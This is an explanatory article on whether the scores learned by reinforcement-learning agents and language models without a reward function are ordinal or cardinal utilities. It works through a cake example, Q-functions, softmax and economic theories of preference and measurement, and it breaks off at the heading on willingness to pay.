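# Ordinal and cardinal utility in value functions learned without a reward function

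## Rewards, value functions and scores learned without a reward

A value function assigns a number to each option open to a decision-maker, who can then choose by comparing numbers instead of working through consequences. Value functions are central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from numerical rewards. There, each number is the total reward expected after taking the option. Many other systems, including language models, also choose by comparing numbers, but nobody specified a reward for those numbers to measure. These systems learn their numbers from examples of what people did or from people's judgments of which of two things was better. It is disputed whether such numbers express how good the options are or only which is better. Economists call the numbers an ordinal utility if only their order has meaning,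 and a cardinal utility if the relative sizes of the gaps between them also have meaning.

### A problem with cake

In *Increasing the Action Gap*, a paper on computing value functions, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) use a decision problem small enough to solve by hand. An agent has an endless supply of cake, and at every step it either eats or abstains. Eating brings an immediate reward of 1, but with probability one half it also makes the agent permanently ill. Abstaining brings no reward and leaves the agent's condition unchanged. Suppose that illness lowers the agent's reward by 0.6 at every step from then on, whatever the agent does.

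The problem contains all the parts of a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of acting over time. A state is the part of the agent's situation that affects what happens next, and here the two states are well and ill. An action is something the agent can do in a state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The reward function, which the designer supplies in advance, gives the number the agent receives. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. "Always eat" and "never eat" are both policies.

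The agent tries to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards over the whole course of events. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward one step away counts for 0.8 of its full value, a reward two steps away for 0.64, and so on. Huang (2022), in *Lagrangian Method for Q-Function Learning (with Applications to Machine Translation)*, explains that discounting by 0.8 is equivalent to adding up rewards at full value in a process that has a 20% chance of stopping at each step.

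An agent that eats once and never again has a return of 1 if it stays well. If it falls ill, its return is 1 − 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.4. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected return is −0.2. An agent that never eats has a return of 0, so the agent should not eat the cake.

### The Q-function and the Bellman equation

A Q-function assigns a number to every action in every state. Huang describes this number as the "perceived benefit" of the action and puts no further condition on it. Other texts use the term more narrowly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for instance, uses it only for the expected return of taking an action and then following some stated policy. Huang's broader sense is the relevant one here because only it covers functions that don't come from a reward.

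The greedy choice in a state is the action with the highest Q-value. This choice takes long-run consequences into account as long as the Q-values do. To make this choice, the agent does not need to know where its actions lead, as it would if it had values only for states.

How does one get numbers that include the long run? The usual answer is the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

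Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average, over possible next states s′, of the highest Q(s′, b)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, R(s, a) is the immediate reward and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. The average weights each next state s′ by its probability, and b ranges over the actions available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the best next action. Q appears on both sides of the equation, but when the discount factor is below 1, exactly one function satisfies it. This function, the Bellman value, gives the expected return from taking an action once and acting optimally from then on.

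In the cake problem, the Bellman equation gives illness a value of −0.6 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = −3 under any policy. Abstaining while well has a value of 0, and eating while well has a value of 1 + 0.8 × (½ × 0 + ½ × −3) = −0.2, the same figure as before.

Larger problems can't be solved by guessing a solution and checking it, so algorithms approach the solution in rounds. They start from arbitrary numbers, put them into the right-hand side, take the result as the new numbers, and repeat. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes how this procedure converges to the optimal value function. In the cake example, starting from zero everywhere, the first round gives eating 1 and abstaining 0, because it counts only immediate rewards. The effect of illness enters gradually over later rounds. After four rounds the two actions are almost equal, at 0.827 for eating and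 0.826 for abstaining. In the fifth, abstaining has the higher value, 0.662 against 0.622, and it remains higher as the values fall towards 0 for abstaining and −0.2 for eating. The greedy choice is therefore already right in the fifth round, when both values are still far from the returns they are meant to equal.

### Optimal Q-functions that are not the Bellman value

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states, as the fundamental theorem of Markov decision processes, that a policy is optimal from every state exactly when it is greedy with respect to the Bellman value. Greedy choice can also produce an optimal policy with other functions, so Huang defines a Q-function as optimal if its greedy policy is optimal, whatever its numerical values. Huang adds that any Q-function with the same order of preference as the Bellman value is also optimal. This holds because greedy choice depends only on which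 action ranks highest in each state, and two functions that order the actions alike rank the same action highest.

Four Q-functions for the healthy agent show the difference:

| Q-function | Eat | Abstain | Greedy choice | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman value | −0.2 | 0 | abstain | yes |
| Value with repeated eating | −0.33 | 0 | abstain | yes |
| Arbitrary numbers in the same order | 7 | 100 | abstain | yes |
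| Constant | 0 | 0 | either | no |

The second row comes from Bellemare and colleagues, who deliberately alter the Bellman equation. In their version, an agent whose action leaves it in the same state repeats that action. The number for eating then becomes the return of eating until illness strikes, −0.33, and the gap between the two actions widens from 0.2 to 0.33. A wider gap is useful when the numbers are estimates, because it takes a larger error to put the wrong action on top. They also prove that a family of such alterations keeps the best action ranked first. The top number still equals the Bellman value in their scheme, but the numbers for the inferior actions need not match theirs or even converge.

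A Q-function is optimal if it ranks a best action first, even if it ranks the other actions in a different order from their Bellman values. If three actions have Bellman values of 5, 3 and 1, a Q-function that scores them 5, 1 and 3 reverses the last two but still yields the right choice every time.

A tie for the highest value can lead a greedy agent to choose a worse action. Huang gives a problem with three possible first moves, one of them worse than the other two. The constant function 2 solves a common reformulation of the Bellman equation as an optimisation problem, but it leaves the three moves tied, so a greedy agent may choose the worse one.

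### Logits and the softmax function

A neural network that selects among options usually ends in a layer that computes one number for each of them. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and they need not add up to anything in particular. To get probabilities from them, the network applies the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

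probability of option i = exp(logit of i) / sum of exp(logit of j) over all options j

Logits of 4 and 2 have exponentials of about 54.6 and 7.4, which give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The larger logit always receives the larger probability, so the most probable option is also the one with the highest logit. Huang and Yuan (2023) use this fact in *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* to describe a network without probabilities, treating its logits as a Q-function on which the system acts greedily.

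A system can also draw an option at random according to the probabilities. The probabilities then depend on the temperature, a number by which the system divides the logits before taking exponentials. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of drawing the option with logit 4 from 88% to 73%. At very low temperatures, sampling is almost the same as greedy choice. Huang notes that at a temperature of 0.01, a gap of just 0.1 makes the better-scoring option more than 20,000 times as probable as the other.

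### Learning when there is no reward

Text generation fits the Markov decision process well, except that it has no known reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes how the other parts correspond. The state is the text so far, such as "The color of the sky". An action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The transition is certain and known in advance, because the new token is always added to the end of the text, so that "The color of the sky" becomes "The color of the sky is". If the discount factor is 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as a correct answer of 300, while anything below 1 favours the shorter answer. The reward function is missing because there is no agreed formula for how helpful an answer is or how good a summary is. The paper gives an earlier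 example of the same problem in ALVINN, a self-driving system of the 1980s that learned by imitating human drivers, since good driving is just as hard to put into a formula.

Instead of a reward, developers use records of human behaviour or judgement. The first kind of record is a demonstration, which shows what someone chose. When a translator turns an English sentence into German, for example, each German token is a choice made in a state, which consists of the English sentence and the German written so far. The record contains the tokens the translator chose, but not how good they were or which alternatives, if any, the translator considered. A reward, by contrast, measures how good the agent's action was but doesn't show whether a better one was available.

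The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which adjusts the network to make the demonstrated choices more probable. Each example pushes the chosen option's logit up and the other logits down, and the push is stronger the less probable the network had made that choice. With logits of 4 and 2, the upward push is proportional to 0.12 if the demonstrator chose the first option and 0.88 if they chose the second.

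Huang trained a translation network with a different algorithm, LAMIN1, on 4.5 million sentence pairs, with a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens to choose from at each step. The task formally has a reward, a quality score that arrives once the translation is finished. But the algorithm never uses it, because the reward does not depend on the network's parameters and so drops out of the calculation that adjusts them. Greedily choosing the highest-scoring token at each step reached 27.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human reference translation. The same network trained conventionally had reached 27.3, and only with a search that tracks several partial translations at once. The learned scores were evidently good enough for choosing tokens, but any other scores that ranked the same tokens highest would have produced the same translations.

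The other kind of record is the comparison, which consists of a question, two answers and a rater's mark showing which answer is better. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison includes an answer judged to be worse. It doesn't record how much worse, so a rater who finds one answer slightly clearer leaves the same mark as a rater who finds the other answer dangerous. Developers use many such marks to fit a reward model, a function that scores single answers, and then use its scores as the reward in further training. These scores, derived from judgments of which answer is better, play the role that the designer's reward function has in the cake problem.

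### What 4 and 2 might mean

Suppose a network trained in one of these ways gives two answers to the same question scores of 4 and 2. A system that chooses greedily returns the first answer. What does this show about the answers?

Scores of 4 and 2 for two answers can be interpreted in several ways. They could mean that the first answer is twice as good as the second, but that ratio depends on where zero lies. Subtracting 1 from both scores would make the first answer three times as good without changing how the system behaves. The scores could instead mean that the first answer is better by two units, which leaves open what the unit is and whether the step from 2 to 4 is as large an improvement as a step from 7 to 9 between two other answers. They could also mean only that the first answer is better, in which case scores of 16 and 4 would do just as well. Or the scores may describe frequency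 rather than quality. Sampling at temperature 1, the network would give the first answer 88% of the time, and the people behind the training data might have preferred it about that often.

In the cake problem, we could quickly settle a dispute of this kind by recomputing the Bellman values 0 and −0.2 from the reward function. Those values are expected returns, and their unit is the reward from eating once. The two answers have no reward function to check, and the numbers 4 and 2 would look the same under every one of these readings.

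## Ordinal utility: numbers that only rank

On the weakest reading, the scores 4 and 2 mean only that the first answer is better than the second by some unspecified amount. Economists have a well-developed theory of such numbers, which starts with a person's preferences and then assigns numbers to represent them.

### From preferences to numbers

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe preferences as answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the person states that they prefer x, that they prefer y, or that they find the two equally desirable. The questionnaire doesn't let them say that they like x much better than y, so their answers rank the options without showing how strongly they prefer one to another.

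The answers form a preference relation if they are complete and transitive. Completeness requires that, for every pair x and y, the person finds x at least as good as y, y at least as good as x, or both. Transitivity requires that someone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z.

A utility function gives each option a number, so that x gets at least as high a number as y exactly when the person finds x at least as good as y. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, a person likes a best, is indifferent between b and c, and likes d least. The numbers 5, −1, −1 and −17 represent these preferences, and so do 4, 3, 3 and 2. The drop of 16 from c to d in the first set therefore doesn't measure how strongly the person prefers c to d.

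Applying a strictly increasing transformation to a utility function gives another utility function for the same preferences, because the order of the options doesn't change. Conversely, if u and w both represent the same preferences, a strictly increasing transformation turns u into w. It maps each value of u to the value that w gives the same option. This mapping is well defined because options with equal u-values are equally desirable and so have equal w-values. It is strictly increasing because an option with a higher u-value is preferred and so has a higher w-value. Preferences of this kind therefore determine utility only up to a strictly increasing transformation, which is what it means for the utility to be ordinal.

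Squaring is guaranteed to preserve the order of numbers only if none of them is negative. For example, −3 is less than 2, but their squares are 9 and 4. Logits can be negative, so the exponential is a safer example for them because it always preserves order.

### When a utility function exists

A finite set of options always has a utility function, and Osborne and Rubinstein show how to build one. The options the person likes least get the number 1, the least-liked of the rest get 2, and so on. In their example, a visitor to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. The rightmost seat in the front row gets 1, and the leftmost seat in the back row gets 2,000.

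With infinitely many options, this still works if the options can be arranged in a list. Each option in turn gets a number above those of the worse options already placed and below those of the better ones, or the same number as an earlier option if the person is indifferent between the two. Another number always fits between two different numbers, so the procedure can always continue. Whole numbers may not be enough. Suppose the options are the positive whole numbers, and someone prefers every even number to every odd one and otherwise prefers the larger number. Infinitely many options then rank between 1 and 2, so the utilities cannot all be whole numbers. With fractions, each odd number x can have the utility −1/x and each even number x the utility x. All finite texts over a fixed vocabulary can be listed in order of length, so complete and transitive preferences over a language model's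 possible answers always have a utility function.

A utility function can fail to exist when the set of options is too large to list. The standard example is lexicographic preference, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. Each option is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The person prefers the option with the larger first number and compares the second numbers only to break ties, so (0.3, 0.1) beats (0.2, 0.9), which beats (0.2, 0.8). Suppose these preferences had a utility function. For every first number x, the utility of (x, 1) would be higher than that of (x, 0), so there would be an interval between the two utilities. Intervals for different values of x could not overlap, because any option with a larger first number beats any option with a smaller one. Every interval contains a fraction, so each x could be matched with a different fraction. But Georg Cantor proved that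 there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the utility function cannot exist.

Osborne and Rubinstein credit this example to the economist Gérard Debreu, who also found a condition that excludes such cases. Preferences are continuous if, whenever someone prefers x to y, they also prefer anything close enough to x over anything close enough to y. Lexicographic preferences violate this condition. The pair (1, 1) is preferred to (1, 0), but (0.999, 1) is not, and neither is any other pair with a first number below 1, however close it is to (1, 1). Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over a region without holes or dents, such as this square of number pairs, always have a utility function. Continuity is not necessary, however. A person who ignores everything after the decimal point has discontinuous preferences over amounts of money, yet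 the rounded-down amount is a utility function for them.

### Why economists gave up measuring satisfaction

Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, credit the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto with showing why utility can't be measured from people's choices. Earlier economists, including Alfred Marshall and Léon Walras, had thought utility could be measured with enough facts. A person's utility function determines which of two baskets of goods they will choose, but their choices reveal only how they rank the baskets, because doubling or squaring the function would lead to the same choices. Hicks and Allen number successive positions on a scale of preference 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, and point out that no behaviour could be evidence for one series over another.

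The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a more practical version of Pareto's reasoning, in which social scientists should keep to comparisons because they have no accurate way to measure pleasure. A better measurement method could remove that objection, but it would not affect the argument from choice, which holds even if satisfaction comes in amounts.

The change to ordinal utility made some established concepts, such as marginal utility, unusable. Suppose a person's utility from x apples and y loaves is x times y. With 2 apples and 6 loaves, the marginal utility of apples, the rate at which utility rises with a little more of them, is 6, and that of loaves is 2. If we square the utility function, the marginal utilities become 144 and 48, although the person's choices are the same. The ratio is 3 in both cases, so Hicks and Allen kept it and called it the marginal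 rate of substitution. Here, for small amounts, three loaves just make up for the loss of one apple, and a person's choices can reveal that.

They found no similar way to keep the definition of complementary goods that Pareto and the economist Francis Edgeworth had used, which calls two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other. If utility is x times y, an extra loaf raises the marginal utility of apples. If utility is the logarithm of x times y, an extra loaf leaves the marginal utility of apples unchanged, even though both functions rank all baskets containing both goods in the same way.

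*Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?* sets out the usual history, in which Pareto began the ordinal phase around 1900 and John Hicks ended it with *Value and Capital* in 1939. According to Moscati (2013), the modern concept of cardinal utility entered economics only between 1909 and 1944, during the move to ordinal utility.

### What a ranking can decide

A person who knows exactly what each option will bring needs only a ranking to choose from any set of options, and so does a greedy agent.

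A ranking is also enough for minimax search, a method of choosing moves in games such as chess, where players take turns, both see the whole position and nothing is random. The program scores the positions at which it stops looking ahead, giving higher scores to those that favour it. It assumes that the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score, and at its own turns it picks the move with the highest. Suppose an attacking move lets the opponent choose between positions scored 5 and 1, and a defensive move lets the opponent choose between 4 and 3. Attacking guarantees only 1 and defending guarantees 3, so the program defends. Squaring the scores keeps them in the same order and changes the guarantees to 1 and 9, so the program still defends. Any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves the choice the same, at any depth of search, because taking a maximum or a minimum selects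 one of the scores without combining them.

A choice that involves chance usually calls for averaging utilities, and an average depends on more than their order. Suppose a weekend in Rome has a utility of 3, a weekend in Paris 2 and a weekend at home 0. The choice is between Paris for certain and a coin flip that yields either Rome or home. The flip is a lottery, an option with several possible outcomes of stated probability. Its average utility is 1.5, which is less than 2, so Paris looks better. Squaring the utilities gives Rome 9, Paris 4 and home 0. The order is the same, but the flip now averages 4.5 and beats Paris. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences over the three weekends, so those preferences don't determine whether to take the flip.

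An ordinal utility can't settle whether Paris is better than a lottery between Rome and home, whatever the odds. If home has utility 0 and Rome has utility 1, Paris can have any utility in between. Even a 99% chance of Rome loses to Paris if Paris has utility 0.995, and even a 1% chance beats it if Paris has 0.005. The ranking does settle some comparisons between lotteries. A coin flip between Rome and Paris beats one between Paris and home, because it replaces home with Rome and is otherwise the same. To find out where Paris lies between the other two, one has to ask about preferences between lotteries, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did in 1944.

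The cake problem has the same structure. Eating is a gamble on staying well, so knowing only that health is better than illness isn't enough to decide whether to eat. With values of 0 for being well and −3 for being ill, eating came to −0.2 and abstaining to 0, so the agent should abstain. If being ill had a value of −2, the two states would keep their order, but eating would come to 1 + 0.8 × (½ × 0 + ½ × −2) = 0.2, and the agent should eat.

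### Orders within a context and across contexts

A Q-function ranks the actions available in a given state, and a language model ranks the tokens that could follow a given text. A within-context order is a set of separate rankings, one for each state or text. An overall order puts all pairs of context and option in a single ranking, so it also compares an answer to one question with an answer to another.

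Suppose a network assigns logits of 4 and 2 to two answers to a cooking question, and logits of 10 and 9 to two answers to a legal question. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 for the cooking answers, and 0.73 and 0.27 for the legal ones. The better answer to each question stays the same, but the order across questions changes because softmax divides by a different sum for each question. Both legal answers have higher logits than both cooking answers, yet the better cooking answer has the highest probability of the four. Adding a constant to all the logits for one question can also change the order across questions. For example, adding 10 to both cooking logits raises them above the legal ones without affecting the choice between the cooking answers.

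Two rankings from different contexts, each with two options, can be merged into one overall ranking without ties in six ways. If only the order within each context has meaning, none of the six is more correct than the others. The choice of overall ranking doesn't affect greedy choice, which only compares options within a context. It matters to a developer who wants to pass the worst-answered questions to a human expert, because that requires comparing answers to different questions.

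Whether people have overall preferences that the numbers could represent depends on what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists have not adopted this definition. Under it, a translator who picks one German word over another shows a preference between words for that place in the sentence, but not between that word and a word in another sentence. Osborne and Rubinstein treat preferences as mental attitudes, which a person can have towards the weather or towards life 3,000 years ago. Such attitudes could include an overall order, but we could not learn it from a record of choices made one context at a time.

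### Cycles and incomparable options

All of this assumes complete and transitive preferences, and there is good evidence that people often don't have them. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire that asked 36 questions about nine holiday packages. Only 15% of the roughly 1,300 people who had responded by April 2018 never violated transitivity. The median respondent violated it in 6 of the 84 sets of three packages. A quarter of the respondents violated it when comparing three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, no utility function can represent those preferences, because a's number would have to be higher than itself.

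Indifference can fail to be transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them, but may still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Preferences can also be incomplete. A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Giving both losses the same number would misdescribe this, because if they were equally bad, sparing a single stone of the pyramids would make their destruction the lesser loss, and most people wouldn't judge that it does.

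The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each exchange she likes. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this works only if stamps and money can be traded together and if she will always pay something more for an exchange she prefers, however much she has already paid. If she stops after one round, her loss is small.

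The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means, just as it is part of what "longer than" means. Others argue that preferences should guide choice, and that cyclic preferences can't, because for every option in the cycle there is another that the person prefers. Critics answer that people also have preferences about things they can't choose, such as which ticket wins a lottery.

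A more modest defence of completeness is that many decisions don't need it. Someone who prefers one of five objects to all the others can choose without ranking the other four. Where incomparability matters, theorists can use several utility functions and count x as better than y only if all of them rank x above y.

The arguments for transitivity concern how a rational person ought to prefer, so they do not show that the people who produce training data have transitive preferences. A network that gives every option a number still imposes a complete and transitive order, because numbers are ordered that way. Suppose three raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. By two votes to one, they prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. No scores the network could give the answers would match all three majority preferences.

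## Cardinal utility and where its unit comes from

If a traveller ranks a weekend in Rome above one in Paris, and Paris above staying at home, an ordinal utility can put Paris anywhere between the other two, while a cardinal utility fixes its relative position between them. The only functions that serve as well as a cardinal utility u have the form a × u + b, where a is positive. Replacing u with one of these is called a positive affine transformation, and it changes only the zero and the unit.

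Temperature scales differ in the same way. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32. The rise from 20 to 40 °C is twice the rise from 10 to 20 °C, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, at 36 degrees against 18. But 40 °C is not twice as hot as 20 °C, because the ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where the two temperatures are 104 and 68 degrees. Likewise, the ratio of two differences in cardinal utility is meaningful, but the ratio of two utilities is not.

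The size of a unit of utility, like the size of a degree, is a convention, but something has to make each unit equal to the next. In a mercury thermometer, the expansion of the mercury does this. An alcohol thermometer with evenly spaced marks that agrees with it at two temperatures will read slightly differently between them, because the two liquids don't expand in proportion to each other. For utility, the candidates are the odds a person accepts, how much better they judge one thing to be than another, how often they choose it, and how much they would pay for it.

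### Building a scale from lotteries

Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002) recounts that economists had only just eliminated cardinal utility when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived it for decisions under uncertainty. They started from a person's preferences between lotteries, and textbooks usually state their assumptions about those preferences as four axioms.

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two lotteries, and not just any two outcomes. This covers every mixture of outcomes, such as a 13% chance of Rome and an 87% chance of Paris.
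- **Transitivity.** This requirement, too, now applies to lotteries as well as outcomes.
- **Continuity.** If the person prefers x to y and y to z, then some probability p makes them indifferent between y for certain and a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise. If z is death, a person may insist that no p is high enough, although people who drive to the airport do accept a small risk of death for a weekend away.
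- **Independence.** If the person prefers L to M, they also prefer a chance of L to the same chance of M when both lotteries otherwise yield the same third thing. Someone who prefers Paris to a coin flip between Rome and home should prefer a 10% chance of Paris to a 10% chance of the coin flip, if the other 90% brings a weekend in Oslo either way.

The theory also treats a lottery whose prize is another lottery as a single lottery with the same final chances.

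To build the traveller's scale, we assign 1 to the best outcome, Rome, and 0 to the worst, home. We then offer her a choice between Paris for certain and a lottery between Rome and home, and vary the chance of Rome. At 50% she takes Paris, and at 90% she takes the lottery. By continuity, she is indifferent at some chance in between. If that chance is 70%, Paris has a utility of 0.7.

We can use this number to predict choices we haven't asked her about. Suppose she is offered a coin flip between Paris and home. By independence, we can replace Paris with the lottery she finds equally good, which leaves a 35% chance of Rome and a 65% chance of home. The coin flip therefore has a utility of 0.35, which is the average of 0.7 for Paris and 0 for home. We can reduce any other lottery over the three weekends to a chance of Rome in the same way. Independence also implies that she prefers a higher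 chance of Rome to a lower one, so she ranks all these lotteries by their average utility, known as expected utility.

If we had assigned 100 to Rome and 20 to home, Paris would be at 76, which is still 70% of the way from home to Rome. Squaring the original numbers would move Paris to 0.49, and the squared numbers would wrongly predict some of her choices between lotteries.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that even this result depends on taking averages. The exponential of expected utility ranks lotteries in the same order as expected utility itself. With exponentials, home has the number 1, Paris 2.01 and Rome 2.72, and we value a lottery by raising each number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The traveller's choices do not change, but Paris is now only 59% of the way from home to Rome. Baccelli and Mongin therefore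 call the utility relatively cardinal, meaning that it is unique up to the choice of zero and unit once we decide to value lotteries by averaging.

The procedure also assumes that people take the stated probabilities at face value. The philosopher Patrick Suppes doubted this, and Baccelli and Mongin describe the trouble he and his colleagues had finding an event that their subjects treated as an even chance. Some subjects seemed to prefer betting on one side of a fair coin to betting on the other. The experimenters eventually used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces.

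### The Allais case against independence

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a set of choices in which many people violate the independence axiom. In the usual dollar version, a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the prize.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
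| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain, and prefer D to C because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the first 11 tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. The independence axiom therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

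No utilities fit the common pattern of preferring A to B and D to C. Preferring A to B means that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million plus 0.01 times the utility of receiving nothing, while preferring D to C means that it is less.

The statistician Leonard Savage replied that the common pattern is a mistake. He had made the same choices himself, but after setting the options out by ticket number he changed his mind about the second pair. In his view, the axioms describe how a rational person would choose, and people's actual choices can violate them. Allais thought that people could knowingly choose A and D and still be rational.

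Others defend the independence axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. Someone who draws ticket 1 under B gave up a certain million and will regret it, while under D they were probably going to get nothing anyway. If getting nothing under B and getting nothing under D are different outcomes, the choices are consistent with the axiom. But with enough such distinctions, the axiom would no longer rule out any choices.

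A third group of theorists weakens the axiom. In rank-dependent utility, a person gives each outcome a weight that depends on its probability and on its rank among the possible outcomes, so the step from 99% to certainty can matter more than the step from 10% to 11%. These weights also affect the unit. Suppose the traveller treats a 70% chance of the better outcome as if it were 60%. If she is indifferent between that gamble and Paris, then Paris has a utility of 0.6 rather than 0.7, so we have to know how she weights the odds before we can work out the utility from them.

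### Judged strength of preference

We could also ask the traveller, without using chance, how much better one weekend is than another. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, give the example of a doctor who rates five cities where she might work. She gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. These numbers rank the cities, but their differences also show how much she values each move. Moving from Boston to San Francisco, a difference of 40 points, is a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago, a difference of 15.

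A function that represents both rankings is a measurable value function. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* describes it as an interval scale for preferences under certainty, which is the same kind of scale as Celsius.

If the traveller finds the step from home to Paris exactly as large as the step from Paris to Rome, Paris has the value 0.5. If she told us only that the second step was larger, we would know that Paris was in the lower half of the scale but not where. With a continuous range of options, such as salaries, an analyst can ask for the midpoint, then for the midpoint of each half, and so on until the scale is fine enough.

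The method assumes that people can rank improvements as consistently as they rank options. For example, if one improvement is larger than another, undoing the first should be a larger loss than undoing the second. And if two successive improvements are each larger than the corresponding improvements in another sequence, their total should be larger too.

Many economists have doubted that such judgements belong in their subject. The Mises Institute's *Utility Theory* retells an example from the economist Lionel Robbins, who said he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. Twenty years earlier, Oskar Lange had pointed out that a person's choices among such paintings would reveal only the ranking. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who said if someone asked him to compare strengths of preference, he would respond "by asking what it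 meant". In Dyer's experience as a decision analyst, most people are quite willing to answer.

A choice may reveal the comparison. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a 1955 proposal by Suppes and Muriel Winet, in which a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her decision shows which exchange she considers the greater improvement. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the most promising way to base strength of preference on choice. It requires that the goods not affect each other's value. If the traveller had one weekend at home and one in Paris, she could upgrade either by one step. She would then have two weekends in Paris, or one in Rome and one at home. She might choose the second for the variety, even if both steps were equally large.

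### How often a person chooses

People don't always make the same choice when they face the same options again, and this inconsistency offers another unit for utility. Psychologists had long measured sensations by how often people notice a difference between two stimuli. Davidson and Marschak (1958) apply the idea to utility in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. They define the utility gap between a and b as at least as large as the gap between c and d exactly when the person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d.

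Turning choice frequencies into distances requires a rule. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the value of each option fluctuates around an average, following a bell curve, and that a person picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. The spread of the fluctuations then serves as the unit. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a number that works like a logit in the softmax function, and the difference between two options' numbers is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. For pairs of options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for fitting reward models.

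Suppose the traveller chooses Paris over home 75% of the time and Rome over Paris 90% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. Under Luce's rule, the utility gaps are the logarithms of these odds, 1.10 and 2.20, so Paris is one third of the way from home to Rome. Thurstone's bell curve gives gaps of 0.67 and 1.28, which put Paris 0.34 of the way. Both rules can be wrong about her, and her choices between Rome and home can test them. Luce's rule predicts that she will choose Rome 96% of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 97%.

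Debreu, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, showed that frequencies can determine a cardinal utility without either formula. Davidson and Marschak set out his three conditions:

1. There are enough options to fill the gaps. If someone chooses b over a more than 60% of the time and c over a less than 60% of the time, there is an option they choose over a exactly 60% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage.
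2. If they choose a over b at least as often as c over d, they also choose a over c at least as often as b over d. Utilities require this, because if u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d), then u(a) − u(c) is at least u(b) − u(d).
3. The frequency of choosing x over z depends continuously on the frequencies for x over y and for y over z.

If all three conditions hold, the utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Three weekends are too few to satisfy the first condition. Without Luce's or Thurstone's formula, the traveller's frequencies show only that the utility of Paris is closer to that of home than to that of Rome.

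All these approaches assume that equal frequencies mean equal gaps, whatever the options are. Davidson and Marschak recognize that this assumption fails for choices that a person always makes. Almost everyone will always take 6 cents over 5 cents, and thousands of dollars over nothing, yet the two gaps are hardly equal. They therefore restrict the theory to pairs of options where the person sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

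Some options are easier to compare than others. Baccelli and Mongin recall Savage's example of a boy who can't decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, though he leans slightly towards the pony. He can't decide between the pony and a better bicycle either, though he leans slightly towards the bicycle. But he never hesitates to take the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If he follows each slight leaning 52% of the time, Luce's rule predicts that he will pick the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 54% of the time. The two bicycles are so alike that even a modest advantage decides his choice, while a pony is hard to compare with either.

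### Willingness to pay

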